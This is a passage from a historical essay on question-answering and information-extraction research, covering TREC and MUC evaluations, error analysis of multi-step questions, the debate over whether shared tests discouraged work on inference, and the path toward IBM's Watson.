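Yet even the best scores with the diagnosis were below 0.4. Stöber and colleagues concluded that an accurate diagnosis was not enough for good results. A system still had to recognize which of the many articles on lupus would help a doctor choose a treatment, and then rank them. We can't tell how close to 1 a person could have come, because the results include no human ranking for comparison.

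### Diagnosing by search

Some groups tried to infer the diagnosis automatically, mostly by treating it as another search problem. D'hondt and colleagues collected 2,496 Wikipedia articles and 1,796 pages from the health site MedlinePlus, each about one disease. Their program used the text of the case to search these pages and took the title of the best match as the diagnosis. It did only moderately well on the 20 cases with official diagnoses.

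Stöber and colleagues searched five health and reference sites through Google and extracted the diseases named in the titles of the results. One of their examples is a pregnant woman whose anaemia does not improve with iron and who has several abnormal blood and urine results. The extracted diseases include iron-deficiency anaemia, an understandable match because the summary contains both "anaemia" and "iron". But a doctor would look for another explanation because the iron treatment failed. The program treated evidence against the diagnosis as evidence for it.

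A search that returns one page at a time is also a poor model of how people diagnose. IBM researchers asked experts to explain how they solved medical questions of this kind. Many drew a graph that connected the first signs and symptoms to their most likely causes, and those causes to a conclusion. The evidence for these connections was generally spread across several documents.

### Working out the answer first

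A clinical question-answering system from the University of Maryland was meant for doctors who already knew what problem they were asking about, so it avoided diagnosis. It used a model from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on published research. The model divides a clinical question into the patient's problem, the treatment or test being considered, its alternative and the outcome. For the question "Does drug A relieve joint pain in lupus better than drug B?", the problem is lupus, the treatment is drug A, the alternative is drug B and the outcome is less joint pain.

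The program used medical knowledge and statistical methods to extract the same elements from the abstracts of medical articles. It could then look for abstracts that matched the question, taking into account the kind of clinical task and the strength of the evidence. MUC systems worked in a similar way, with a template for terrorist attacks instead of medical studies. The approach suited medicine because large dictionaries such as UMLS already existed and studies tend to report the same kinds of information. But the program extracted what an abstract stated about a treatment, so it did not have to work out what was wrong with a patient.

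Goodwin and Harabagiu (2017), in *Knowledge Representations and Inference Techniques for Medical Question Answering*, did try to infer answers about a patient. Their system reversed the usual order of search and extraction by first inferring likely answers to the question and then looking for articles that contained them. It inferred the answers using a network of symptoms, diseases, tests and treatments, built automatically from a large collection of patient records. The connections reflected how often these things occurred together.

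In the lupus case, such a system would use the joint pain, rash and laboratory results to estimate which treatments are most probable for the patient. It could then rank an article about one of those treatments highly even if the article had few words in common with the case. This is inference with background knowledge, the fourth step of the scale, because no single record or article has to contain both the patient's findings and the answer. The program learned its connections from records, whereas people had to write the axioms in TACITUS and COGEX by hand.

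On the Clinical Decision Support track data, Goodwin and Harabagiu report that their method improved the ranking of articles by 49% over the best earlier results. This is a larger relative gain than Virginia Tech got from being given the correct diagnosis, though the two gains are measured from different baselines. The system could also infer tests and treatments, which the official diagnosis did not supply. However, the researchers compared several case representations and inference methods on the TREC data. If they chose the best combination using the same cases on which they measured the gain, 49% is probably too high an estimate for new patients.

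## Why did the systems stop after one step?

One of the 2007 TREC questions was "Who took over the House of Chanel in 1983?", and the answer is the designer Karl Lagerfeld. The series, which Dang and colleagues print in full, also includes questions about the company's founder, its president and the museums that have displayed its clothing, but none about Lagerfeld himself. An assessor who wanted to know where he came from could have asked in a single sentence, "Where was the person who took over the House of Chanel in 1983 born?", and the correct answer would have been Hamburg.

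The made-up question "Where was the person who took over Chanel born?" combines two ordinary factoid questions. A good system of 2007 had a fair chance of finding who took over Chanel, and a fair chance of finding where Karl Lagerfeld was born, but the usual method fails when someone asks both at once.

### One question, one search

Suppose the collection has two useful articles. A report on Chanel says that Lagerfeld took over in 1983, and a profile of Lagerfeld says that he was born in Hamburg. Neither article gives both his birthplace and the year he joined Chanel.

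The question begins with "where", so the system classifies the answer as a location. It searches for words such as "took over", "Chanel", "1983" and "born", and collects the place names in the best passages. The report on the company ranks high, and the place it mentions is probably Paris. An article on the founder, Coco Chanel, might also rank high, because it contains "Chanel" and "born". She was born in Saumur, so the system is likely to answer Paris or Saumur.

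| Step | What the system does | What the question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer type | Predicts a location | A person first, then a location |
| Search | Uses words from the question | A second search for "Lagerfeld", which is not in the question |
| Passage | Looks for one passage that matches the whole question | One passage about the takeover and another about the birth |
| Candidates | Keeps only places | Keeping "Karl Lagerfeld" until the second search |

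The report on the company contains Lagerfeld's name, which is the missing search term. But the system is collecting places and cannot store a person's name.

The method could still work if an article contained both facts, for instance in "Lagerfeld, who took over Chanel in 1983, was born in Hamburg". Whether a question needs two steps therefore depends on the collection as well as the question. A system that searched the web might find such a sentence about a famous designer, but it would be less likely to find one about the manager of a small factory.

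### What the early stages discarded

A system could avoid the second search if it had already turned the articles into a record of who did what and who was born where. Extraction systems built such records, but only for the facts in their templates. Hobbs's MUC-5 paper, *The Generic Information Extraction System*, describes an extraction system as a series of modules that "at each step add structure and often lose information, hopefully irrelevant".

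What counts as irrelevant depends on the task. In FASTUS, four of the five stages worked within single sentences, and the event patterns skipped text that was irrelevant to the task. A template for management changes would have a slot for Lagerfeld's new post but none for his birthplace. To answer a later question about his birthplace, someone would have to write new patterns and process the articles again.

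TREC systems could not choose in advance which facts to extract, and most left even less for a later step to use than MUC systems did. In *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System*, Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues follow one question through the Language Computer Corporation's system: "How much could you rent a Volkswagen bug for in 1966?" The system retrieved 60 passages containing "Volkswagen" and "bug". It then discarded those without "rent" or the year, including one about a basketball player who owned such a car. Two passages remained. The better one contained two amounts of money, $1 and $29.95, and the system correctly chose $1.

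The system returned a string of at most 50 characters and did not build a general record of the rental that it could use to answer another question. IBM's system did label entities throughout the collection in advance, but labeling Lagerfeld as a person does not connect him to Hamburg.

Longer passages did not help either. The Language Computer Corporation's system normally kept ten lines of text on each side of the matching keywords, and it missed answers outside the passage when it kept fewer. Accuracy also fell when it kept more. The system ranked candidates largely by how close they were to the keywords, and with more candidates to rank, it more often left the right one out of its top five.

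Fully analyzing every document was too slow. The collection had about a million documents, and Moldovan and colleagues write that practical systems could not apply slow methods, parsing in particular, to very large amounts of text. This explains why systems had no general record of the facts, but a system could do without one if it searched twice.

### Searching again for the same answer

The Language Computer Corporation's system had some of what it needed to split a question. It parsed each question and recorded which words depended on each other, such as "rent" and "1966". For the Chanel question, a good parse would connect "took over" to "person" and "person" to "born", which is roughly where the question should be split.

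The later modules used this analysis mainly to predict an answer type and select keywords. The system predicted 1.5 answer types per question on average, but these were alternatives for a single answer. For "What state does Charles Robb represent?", it allowed either a province or a country, because "state" can mean both. It could not specify a person first and a location second.

It could also search more than once. The full version had three feedback loops, which Moldovan and colleagues added one at a time. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

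| Version | What the added loop does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | – | 0.421 |
| Passage retrieval | Drops a keyword if there are too few passages, adds one if there are too many | 0.468 |
| Related words | Replaces keywords with related words from WordNet | 0.542 |
| Logic | Tries other keywords if a theorem prover cannot connect question and passage | 0.572 |

Repeated searching clearly helped, but each loop retried the same question. Suppose the Chanel search returns too few passages and the system drops "born". It may then find many articles that name Lagerfeld, but it still looks for a place in them and finds Paris. To get to Hamburg, the system would have to look for a person, save the name and then search for that person's birthplace.

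Splitting questions into parts doesn't look far beyond what the company had already built, and both START and InSicht did it with hand-written rules. IBM's constraint-based system even submitted extra questions, though its developers had chosen them in advance. So a lack of suitable technology only partly explains why the systems stopped after one step. A group also needed a reason to expect that splitting questions would help.

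### How much knowledge and reasoning the questions required

The words "took over" cause a different problem. A person who takes over a company has usually bought it or become its chief executive, but Lagerfeld became chief designer. An article might say only that he "has designed the collections since 1983", and a system then needs to know something about fashion houses to recognize this as the event in the question.

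Moldovan and colleagues give "How did Socrates die?" as a similar case. The text says he drank poisoned wine, and a system has to connect this with dying. The researchers ranked question-answering systems in five classes by the reasoning they could do, and sorted 1,460 questions from TREC 1999 to 2001 by the class of system each required.

| What the system can do | Example of a question | Share of questions | Score |
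|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts stated in a text | "Where is Perth?" | 67.5% | 0.641 |
| Use simple reasoning to connect question and answer | "How did Socrates die?" | 27.9% | 0.406 |
| Combine documents | "Name 20 countries that produce coffee." | 1.7% | 0.760 |
| Use earlier questions as context | "How long was the Varyag?", then "How wide?" | 2.9% | 0.729 |
| Reason by analogy about open questions | "Is the US out of recession?" | 0% | – |

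By this classification, more than a quarter of the questions required some reasoning, and the system did much worse on them than on questions about stated facts. However, "simple reasoning" includes connecting different wordings, so the 27.9% does not measure how many questions required inference in the sense used here.

The scores do not fall steadily as the ranking goes up. NIST's assessors wrote the list and context questions, and the context questions turned out easier than intended. Each follow-up question also came with extra keywords from the questions before it. The list score may also overstate performance. If Moldovan and colleagues applied the reciprocal rank in the usual way, one correct country in first place was enough for full marks on a question asking for coffee-producing countries. The score is also based on only 25 questions.

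The Chanel question does not quite fit any of these classes. Like a list question, it requires two documents. Like a follow-up question, it depends on the answer to an earlier question, but the system has to work out what that earlier question is.

Lexical knowledge made a large difference on the questions TREC did ask. WordNet supplied facts such as "a pilot is a kind of aviator" and "an aviator is a kind of person." Without it, the system's score fell to 59% of its normal level, and its score on questions beginning with "what" fell to 37%. Moldovan and colleagues acknowledged that the company's 2002 system, even with WordNet and the theorem prover COGEX, lacked many of the rules it needed to connect one phrasing to another.

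But missing knowledge does not explain why a system would stop halfway through the Chanel question, because both facts are in the articles and the name "Lagerfeld" is enough to connect them. More knowledge would make each step more likely to succeed, but a system would need it only for a slightly different question, such as which country Lagerfeld was born in, if the articles did not include the fact that Hamburg is in Germany.

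### Where the errors began

Moldovan and colleagues also examined why their system failed. They used a version without feedback loops, in which ten modules ran one after another. For each question it got wrong, they looked for the earliest module that had made the right answer unreachable. They published the analysis in 2002 and a longer version in 2003. These figures come from the longer version.

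| Module | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling | 1.9% | The question has "Niagra", so the search misses articles on Niagara Falls |
| Analyse the question | 5.2% | In "Where did the Maya people live?", the system takes "live" for a noun and makes it a required keyword |
| Predict the answer type | 36.4% | Asked in what "area of the world" the Six Day War took place, the system looks for a quantity |
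| Select keywords | 8.9% | For "Where did the Battle of the Bulge take place?", it requires the word "place" |
| Add related keywords | 25.7% | It searches for the "murder" rate in Windsor, Ontario, but the article has "homicides" |
| Retrieve passages | 1.6% | It finds 600 passages for the first US vice president and checks 500; John Adams is in one of the last |
| Filter passages | 1.6% | It discards passages about Montana becoming a state because they lack the word "year" |
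| Identify candidates | 8.0% | It fails to recognize the pilot Trout as a person |
| Rank candidates | 6.3% | It puts the US population sixth, behind numbers that are closer to the keywords |
| Produce the answer | 4.4% | It cuts off "food" at the end of "Metabolism is the process of breaking down food" |

The first five modules, which deal only with the question, account for 78% of the errors, so in most failures the system went wrong before it retrieved any passages. In most of the answer-type errors, the system could not predict any type.

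These percentages are not failure rates for the individual modules, because a wrong answer type counts against the answer-type module even if the ranking would have failed too. The later modules may therefore be worse than the percentages suggest. Repairing the answer-type module would also fix fewer than 36.4% of the errors if some of those questions then failed in a later module.

Moldovan and colleagues write that the weakest link controls the performance of a system like this, but small errors also add up when no link is especially weak. If each of ten modules works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole sequence works only 60% of the time. A two-step question goes through the sequence twice, and both passes succeed only 36% of the time.

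The second step may also be unable to detect a wrong answer from the first. The question about Trout was "Who held the endurance record for women pilots in 1929?" The system missed her name and chose Ray Wagner, an archivist quoted in the same article. If the next step had been to find the record holder's date of birth, the system would have searched for Wagner's. It might have found the correct date for him, with nothing to indicate that he was the wrong person.

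### Two steps at 70.6%

The 2007 results give a rough idea of how well systems would have answered two-step questions if they had been able to split them. If a system answers a share *p* of single questions correctly and its steps fail independently, it gets through *n* steps with probability

$$p^n$$

The table applies this to the three most accurate groups of 2007.

| Group | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
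|---|---|---|---|
| Lymba | 70.6% | 49.8% | 35.2% |
| Language Computer Corporation | 49.4% | 24.4% | 12.1% |
| Saarland University | 28.9% | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Splitting questions might have been worth the effort for Lymba, which could hope to answer about half of the two-step questions. Saarland had the third-best score, but even with a perfect splitting procedure it would have answered only about one in twelve correctly. A group in that position had much more to gain from improving its answers to single-step questions.

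InSicht, the German system that split questions, answered about 37% of ordinary questions correctly, so two independent steps should succeed about 14% of the time. Splitting let it answer 18 more questions correctly out of the roughly 133 suitable ones it had otherwise missed, which is also about 14%. The match is partly luck, because the program failed to split some questions it should have, and the parts of a split question need not be as hard as an ordinary question.

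The steps are also unlikely to be independent. Both halves of the Chanel question are easier if newspapers write a lot about Lagerfeld. Lymba's system failed on 29.4% of single questions. If both steps always failed together, it would answer 70.6% of two-step questions. If the failures never overlapped, it would answer 41.2%. The estimate of 49.8% assumes independence, so shared difficulty would push the true figure above it.

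The average for single questions may also be wrong for a particular chain, because scores varied with the type of question. In the tests by Moldovan and colleagues, "where" questions scored 0.657 and "who" questions 0.550, but the five questions that began "How old" scored only 0.040. TREC's accuracy figures are also slightly too strict for estimating how well a chain would work. A system that found Lagerfeld's name but cited the wrong article got no credit, even though the name would have worked in a second search.

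A system could limit how errors accumulate from step to step by keeping several candidate answers. On the 200 questions from 1999, the Language Computer Corporation's system had a right answer among its first five for 141, or about 70%. Its mean reciprocal rank of 0.578 implies that its first answer was right for only 45% to 55% of the questions. Passing all five answers to the next step would therefore keep many right answers that would be lost if the system passed on only the first.

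The system would then need a way to choose among the five candidates. Suppose the candidates for the Chanel takeover include Coco Chanel and Karl Lagerfeld. A search for their dates shows that Coco Chanel died in 1971, so she cannot have taken over in 1983. IBM's constraints worked this way.

Such checks help most when the answers come from different sources. If a system takes both the name and the dates from one confused article, the two may agree and both be wrong. Each extra candidate also requires another search, which can introduce new errors.

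### Why series of questions did not require a chain

TREC's question series seem to contradict this explanation, because a rule let systems use their answers to earlier questions. NIST's *TREC 2005 Question Answering Track Guidelines* say this rule models some of the processing a system would need for a dialogue with a user.

Most questions in a series did not depend on an earlier answer. NIST had tried ten short series in 2001. One series, given in the *QA Context Task*, asked how many species of spider there are, how many are poisonous to humans, and what percentage of spider bites in the US are fatal. A system needs to know that the second question is about spiders, but it doesn't need the total number of species. According to *QA Context Results*, systems could answer later questions after failing on earlier ones, because the first question had led them to a small set of relevant documents.

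In 2004 NIST deliberately kept earlier answers out of later questions, although Voorhees notes that a person in a real conversation would probably mention them. Systems therefore didn't need to remember the conversation. *Using Question Series To Evaluate Question Answering System Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2005) reports that some groups added the subject of the series to each question and processed the questions separately.

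Some later questions seem to need more than one step but can be answered in one. A 2005 series on the return of Hong Kong to China included a question about the date, followed by "Who was the Chinese President at the time of the return?" A system could find the date first and then look up who was president in July 1997. But a report on the ceremony would probably name Jiang Zemin, so one search for the event might be enough.

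The question about the first Shiite imam, followed by "Where is his tomb?", is a better counterexample. A system that only adds "Shiite" to the second question may find the tomb of the first imam, Ali, in Najaf, or that of the third, Hussein, in Karbala. It needs the earlier answer to choose reliably between them. But NIST had already split the problem into two questions, so the system only had to work out who "his" referred to.

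The Chanel question would work the same way in a series. After "Who took over the House of Chanel in 1983?", an assessor could ask "Where was he born?" A system that had answered "Karl Lagerfeld" could replace "he" with his name and run its usual search. It could handle the second step this way as long as its first answer was right and someone else had split the question.

### Why lists did not require one either

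Systems also combined documents to answer list questions, such as "What museums have displayed Chanel clothing?" But Voorhees describes a list question as shorthand for asking the same factoid question many times, so a system can find each museum without first finding another.

An error therefore does less damage in a list than in a chain. Suppose a list has seven right answers, the median for 2007, and a system has a 70.6% chance of finding each one. On average it will find about five. If it returns five right answers and no wrong ones, its F-score is 83%. A chain of seven steps with the same chance of success at each step would reach the right answer only 9% of the time. Systems scored much lower than 83% on real lists, partly because they also returned wrong items, but missing one item did not stop a system from finding the others. In the Chanel question, a system that misses Lagerfeld's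 name cannot search for his birthplace.

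## Did the evaluations discourage work on inference?

A TREC group that taught its system to split the Chanel question would have gained almost nothing on the official test, because assessors rarely asked questions that needed splitting. IBM's check for impossible numbers had hardly changed its score. Some researchers worried that the evaluations discouraged work on deeper methods, while others credited shared tests with much of the field's progress.

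### The complaint

MUC templates specified in advance which facts would be scored. TREC required a factoid answer to be short and supported by one document. A group with six months until the next test could add patterns for common wordings and expect a higher score. If it spent those months on a general reasoning program, it might have no results to present at the conference.

Some of the people who planned the evaluations shared this worry. Grishman's *Whither Written Language Evaluation?* reports two complaints about MUC, and MUC-5 in particular. One was that groups had spent much of their time encoding details of the subject instead of learning how to process language in general. The other was that the methods that worked for extraction might not work for other tasks that require understanding. Grishman and Sundheim add that systems were coming to rely on local pattern matching and that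 too little work was going into deeper understanding.

The British information-retrieval researcher Karen Sparck Jones made a different and harsher complaint. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she calls the extraction tests "very artificial and very strange" because the organizers never specified what anyone would use the extracted facts for. She imagines a report that "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies", and a template with a slot for the reason for the kidnapping. The reason could be that the victim was a Grandian, that he was a conspicuous one, or that he formally represented his country. Nobody can say which answer is right without knowing what the template is for.

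Sparck Jones wanted evaluations to involve real users. She does not argue that the tests required too little inference, but her example helps explain why the organizers had trouble testing inference. The date of a kidnapping is the same for every user, whereas the best description of its motive depends on what the user wants to know. The MUC-6 annotators had a similar problem when they had to infer whether an executive was already on the job.

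### The defence

In *Session 3*, Lynette Hirschman of MITRE, a non-profit research organization, defended common evaluations. She attributes part of the success of DARPA's language programs to them, because they focused attention on particular problems. She says this focus led to rapid improvement, more sharing of technical information and broader participation. Critics and defenders therefore agreed that the tests directed research, but disagreed about whether they directed it well.

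Like Sundheim, Hirschman notes that understanding has no output of its own to score. The usual solution was to connect the language program to an application and check the answers. To test whether programs understood spoken questions about flights, each group had to build a whole air-travel information system. Hirschman estimates that an evaluation of this kind required more than five person-years of work annually, or at least $500,000. Organizers could not afford a separate test for every ability they cared about.

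In *Natural language question answering*, Hirschman and Gaizauskas (2001) call open evaluations "enormous drivers of progress". They also acknowledge that formal tests are always abstractions of the real problem, designed mainly to be easy to score and repeat.

Shared scoring also let developers of reasoning systems show that their methods worked. The theorem prover COGEX raised the Language Computer Corporation's score in 2002, so the rules did not penalize reasoning that produced more right answers. However, this defence of the evaluations covers only the kinds of reasoning that helped answer the questions, and few questions required a program to combine facts from two articles.

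### Seven tests for MUC-6

The organizers tried to change what MUC rewarded. In December 1993, researchers and government representatives met in San Diego and proposed seven separate tests for MUC-6. Each group could choose which ones to enter.

| Proposed test | What a system had to do | Part of the final MUC-6? |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Find names, dates and amounts | Yes |
| Parsing | Mark the phrases in each sentence | No |
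| Predicate-argument structure | Identify who did what to whom | No |
| Word sense | Choose the dictionary sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb | No |
| Coreference | Link expressions for the same thing | Yes |
| Mini-MUC | Fill a short event template | Yes, on executive succession |
| Cross-document coreference | Link people, things and events across articles | No |

The planners called the tests of predicate-argument structure, word sense and coreference "SemEval", short for "Semantic Evaluation". (The SemEval workshops that began in 2007 are a different series.) The tests would score steps that a program might take to produce a template, so a group could get credit for better analysis even if its templates did not improve. Grishman describes the choice of steps as a bet on how the technology would develop, since a program might understand text without making these relationships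 explicit.

The three tests mostly measured what a program needs before it can infer. If a text contains "Ruby killed Oswald" and "Oswald killed Kennedy", predicate-argument structure lets a program answer "Ruby" when asked who killed Lee Harvey Oswald, but a single sentence already states that answer. Coreference goes further by connecting sentences. Cross-document coreference would have connected articles. Earlier MUC tests never required this, even though several articles often reported the same event.

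The plan also allowed an experiment that might have settled part of the dispute. A group could give its extraction program the correct answers to the SemEval tests as input and see whether its templates improved. A large improvement would have suggested that the programs were losing points because they understood too little, while little change would have supported the SRI researchers' view that extraction did not need much understanding.

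### Why only coreference survived

In spring 1994, volunteers annotated a short newspaper article by hand for named entities and the three SemEval tests. Grishman and Sundheim report problems with all three:

- For coreference, annotators had trouble identifying parts of things and subsets of groups, and telling the two apart. The planners later limited the test to expressions for exactly the same thing.
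- For word sense, the dictionary WordNet sometimes made such fine distinctions that annotators could not apply them consistently.
- For predicate-argument structure, almost every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases raised a new question that the group had to settle together.

In June 1994 the planners decided that the program was too ambitious. They kept only coreference, because its problems seemed the easiest to fix and they believed it was critical to extraction. They also noted that most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures, and that word senses mattered little when all the articles were about one subject.

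This last argument is somewhat circular. The planners had proposed the tests because systems relied on shallow methods, then dropped two of them partly because such systems did not need the abilities those tests measured. But the practical problem was real, because a score is a poor measure of a program if experts cannot agree on the right answers.

Even coreference attracted few groups. According to Grishman and Sundheim, 15 of the 16 participants in MUC-6 entered the named-entity test, but only seven entered coreference. This fits the complaint that groups preferred tasks they could do well on, although named-entity recognition was also closer to a sellable product.

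### A five-year plan for TREC

TREC's planners were even more ambitious. The research roadmap *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering* (Burger, Cardie and colleagues, 2003) was already circulating in 2001. Its 19 authors included Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who wrote or co-wrote most of the track's overviews, and developers of several leading systems. They explain that the first TREC test was simple because this was the only way to get question answering started. They wanted to make the test harder each year until systems could help professional intelligence analysts.

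| Year | New requirement in the plan | Example | Closest thing at TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Combine several documents; recognize unanswerable questions | Who advised Nixon to open relations with China, and why? | List questions and NIL, both in 2001 |
| 2002 | Answer follow-up questions about a topic | Should Amtrak, the US passenger railway, be privatized? | Ten short series in 2001; regular series from 2004 |
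| 2003 | Write an answer and justify it | How did Socrates die? | One supporting document, but no written justification |
| 2004 | Summarize one or more documents | How safe are commercial flights? | Definition questions in 2003, "Other" questions from 2004 |
| 2005 | Answer like an expert, using analogy and comparison | How likely is the Fed to raise interest rates at its next meeting? | Relationship questions in 2005 |

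TREC adopted much of the plan's format but required little of the reasoning the plan called for. A list question required a system to collect items from several documents, but not to combine them to explain something like Nixon's policy. For the question about Socrates, Burger and colleagues wanted a system to add that people who drink something poisoned are likely to die. At TREC, a system could cite an article and leave the assessor to make that inference.

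The schedule was also optimistic. Burger and colleagues rated each subtask as easy, more difficult or advanced, and set aside one year for common-sense reasoning at each level. In 2004, when systems were supposed to summarize the safety of commercial flights, most TREC groups still got most factoid questions wrong, so there was little point in giving them a harder test.

One of the plan's examples shows how easily a question that requires inference can go wrong. One article describes London as the second-largest capital in Europe, and another says Paris is larger than London. Burger and colleagues conclude that Paris is the largest city in Europe. But the articles support this only for capitals, since a city that is not a capital could be larger than both. Assessors would have needed rules about how much a system could assume, as well as a list of right answers.

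### Questions for intelligence analysts

In 2005 TREC added a separate task on relationships, which NIST took from a pilot study in AQUAINT, a question-answering research program for the US intelligence agencies. A relationship meant the ability of one person, organization or country to influence another, for example through money, family ties or the movement of goods.

Four military analysts wrote 25 topics, one of which was about the routes by which weapons reached Colombian insurgents. For that topic, assessors looked for evidence such as a report that planes had carried weapons from Jordan to Peru and dropped them over southern Colombia.

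An analyst would have to decide whom to believe, but a system could get credit for reporting both claims, because the assessors counted nuggets of evidence and did not require a conclusion. The task therefore tested whether a system could find evidence for an inference, but not whether it could make one. The best F-score, with recall weighted three times as heavily as precision, was 28% for a system with human help and 23% for a fully automatic one.

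In 2006 and 2007, TREC developed these questions into a task called complex, interactive question answering (ciQA). Each topic combined a question in a fixed form with a description of what the analyst wanted to know. Dang and colleagues give this example from 2007:

> What evidence is there for transport of [drugs] from [Mexico] to [the U.S.]?

In the description, the analyst also wanted to know how well local or international authorities had succeeded in stopping the traffic. Other forms covered topics such as a country's position on an issue or someone's involvement in an event.

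For each of 30 topics, a system submitted an answer, interacted with an assessor and then submitted a revised one. In 2006 the assessors filled in prepared forms. Simple search methods were competitive that year, and the interaction did not improve the answers much. In 2007 assessors spent five minutes per topic using each group's system over the web.

Dang and colleagues built a simple baseline for comparison with the 2007 scores. It used the question as a search query, took the top 20 documents and returned sentences that contained at least one significant word from the question, up to 5,000 characters. This method scored 32.7% without any reasoning. The best fully automatic system scored 38.8% before any interaction. The best score overall was 50.3%, for a revised answer that people had helped to prepare.

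Most systems beat the baseline, which Dang and colleagues considered encouraging. But if a program can get 32.7% by matching words, the score is a poor measure of inference. Interaction did not reliably improve the answers. Of the 12 revised answers, six scored higher than the first answers and six scored lower. One of the largest gains, from 6.2% to 37.4%, was at least partly due to an indexing problem in the first answer.

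The organizers admitted a serious fault in the design. The assessors who played the users had already written the topics and searched for the answers, so they could not behave like people who needed to learn something. Some groups did not know this when they designed their systems. Assessors also felt rushed, and network problems interrupted some sessions. NIST could not fix the main fault within its usual procedure and decided not to run another interactive task in 2008.

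### A separate test of inference

Textual entailment tested inference separately from the rest of question answering. In 2005 a group led by Ido Dagan of Bar-Ilan University in Israel organized the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, with support from the European research network PASCAL. A system received a short text and a statement, and had to decide whether the statement followed from the text. A statement counted as following if a person reading the text would typically conclude that it was most likely true. Systems could use common background knowledge.

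The organizers saw that question answering, extraction, summarization and other tasks all required this judgment, but that researchers in each field were working on it separately. With a common test, a group could study inference without also building a search engine or predicting answer types. The examples below are invented and reuse the shipyard introduced at the beginning.

| Text | Statement | Does it follow? |
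|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind set up the Norvik shipyard in 1921. | Marta Lind founded a shipyard. | Yes, from the meaning of "set up" |
| Marta Lind set up the Norvik shipyard. She died in Bergen. | The founder of the Norvik shipyard died in Norway. | Yes, by joining the sentences and knowing where Bergen is |
| Marta Lind planned to set up a shipyard. | Marta Lind set up a shipyard. | No, she may have changed her mind |

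The last pair shows why word overlap is not enough, since every word of the statement is in the text.

Half the pairs in the 2005 test were true, so guessing would get about 50% right. Most systems scored between 50% and 60%. In 2006 two systems from the Language Computer Corporation led with about 75% and 74%, while the next-best group scored about 64%. The first was a classifier trained on a large number of additional examples, and the second used the theorem prover COGEX. When inference had its own score, a theorem prover could compete for first place, but it had no clear advantage over a statistical method.

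From 2008 NIST ran the entailment test itself, as part of a new series called the Text Analysis Conference. By then the TREC question-answering track had ended.

### What caused the lack of inference?

The evaluations could direct research. Grishman and Sundheim write that MUC largely shaped the research program in information extraction, and SRI's change from TACITUS to FASTUS is a direct example. But DARPA, the main funder, strongly encouraged the SemEval tests. The organizers narrowed the tests because they could not define the right answers well enough, and there is no sign that they thought inference unimportant.

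The effect of the evaluations also depends on what researchers would have done without them. In the 1970s, Wendy Lehnert developed QUALM, a question-answering program based on a theory of how people understand stories. Hirschman and Gaizauskas describe one of the problems she addressed, in which John orders a hamburger that is so burnt that he leaves the restaurant. To explain why he did not eat it, a program has to use the knowledge that people normally eat what they order and detect that something prevented it this time. This is deeper inference than most TREC questions required, but Burger and colleagues say the processing behind such questions could not scale up to large text collections.

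It is also unclear whether anyone would have paid for more research on inference. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Charles Wayne restarted US funding in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation, after interest in artificial intelligence had collapsed. They believe no other kind of program could have been funded in America at the time. If they are right, the likely alternative to MUC was less research of every kind, including research on inference. Church was a prominent advocate of data-driven methods, so he is not a neutral witness.

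Systems did become more alike, and by 2005 the usual method for factoid questions had not changed for several years. We would expect this if groups copied whatever scored well, but also if one method worked best. Sparck Jones describes similar convergence in speech recognition and document retrieval, and she considers it an achievement that both fields found an effective core technology. But she thought the "current obsession" with small percentage gains in retrieval had become a vicious circle.

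Machine translation is a rough comparison, because DARPA's evaluations had less influence there. *Evaluation and Assessment Techniques* describes how new methods, mostly statistical, emerged in translation and other areas in the early 1990s. These methods involved less reasoning and made better use of faster processors. Translation moved in the same direction as extraction, so the MUC rules cannot fully explain the move away from reasoning. Cheaper computing and larger text collections favoured simple methods regardless of the rules.

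AQUAINT is further evidence against blaming the funders. It paid for part of IBM's work with Cyc and constraints while IBM was competing at TREC, so a group could get money for inference that hardly affected its official score. But the constraints suited so few TREC questions that IBM had to make up its own test to show what they could do. No other group took that test, so the results could not show whether IBM's approach was better than anyone else's.

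## What did it later take to answer questions in several steps?

IBM found a harder test than TREC in the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants respond to clues and lose money for wrong answers. IBM's program Watson beat two human champions in a match in January 2011, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. Watson's predecessor was IBM's TREC system, the one with the Cyc check and the constraints on dates, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the older system lacked.

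### A TREC system on *Jeopardy!*

The older system, PIQUANT, answered about 33% of questions correctly at TREC. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) report in *Building Watson* that IBM spent four weeks adapting it and then tried it on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, of which it answered 13% correctly. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it got only 47% right. The document collection contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so a lack of documents does not explain these results.

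*Jeopardy!* clues were harder to interpret than TREC questions. A TREC group could prepare for answers that were persons, places or dates. In 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues, however, IBM counted about 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue whose answer was castling in chess. About 12% of the clues had no such word.

IBM spent months adding published methods to its old design, with little effect, and then built a new system called DeepQA. The main change was to postpone decisions. In a typical TREC system, choosing the wrong answer type at the start ruled out the right answer. DeepQA collects several hundred candidates and examines about 100 of them closely. It searches again for each one, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. More than 50 small programs then score the evidence, and a model trained on earlier clues weights the scores.

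Some of these programs make the same kinds of checks that reasoning systems made at TREC. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, DeepQA finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Matching words cannot show which of the two men is the answer, but comparing logical forms can. Another program rejects Thoreau as the answer to a clue about a tax collector in 1594 because he was born in 1817. These checks produce only a few of DeepQA's many scores, and none of them has to work every time.

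By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it answered only the 70% of clues it was most confident about. IBM also ran DeepQA on TREC questions, and it answered 51% correctly without changes and 67% after IBM adapted it. The higher score is about twice PIQUANT's, but the best TREC entry of 2007 scored about 71%, possibly on different questions. The new design therefore seems only to have brought IBM level with the leaders on TREC questions.

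### How Watson split a clue

In *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*, Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues describe rules that let Watson split two kinds of clue, so it did not have to find everything in one passage.

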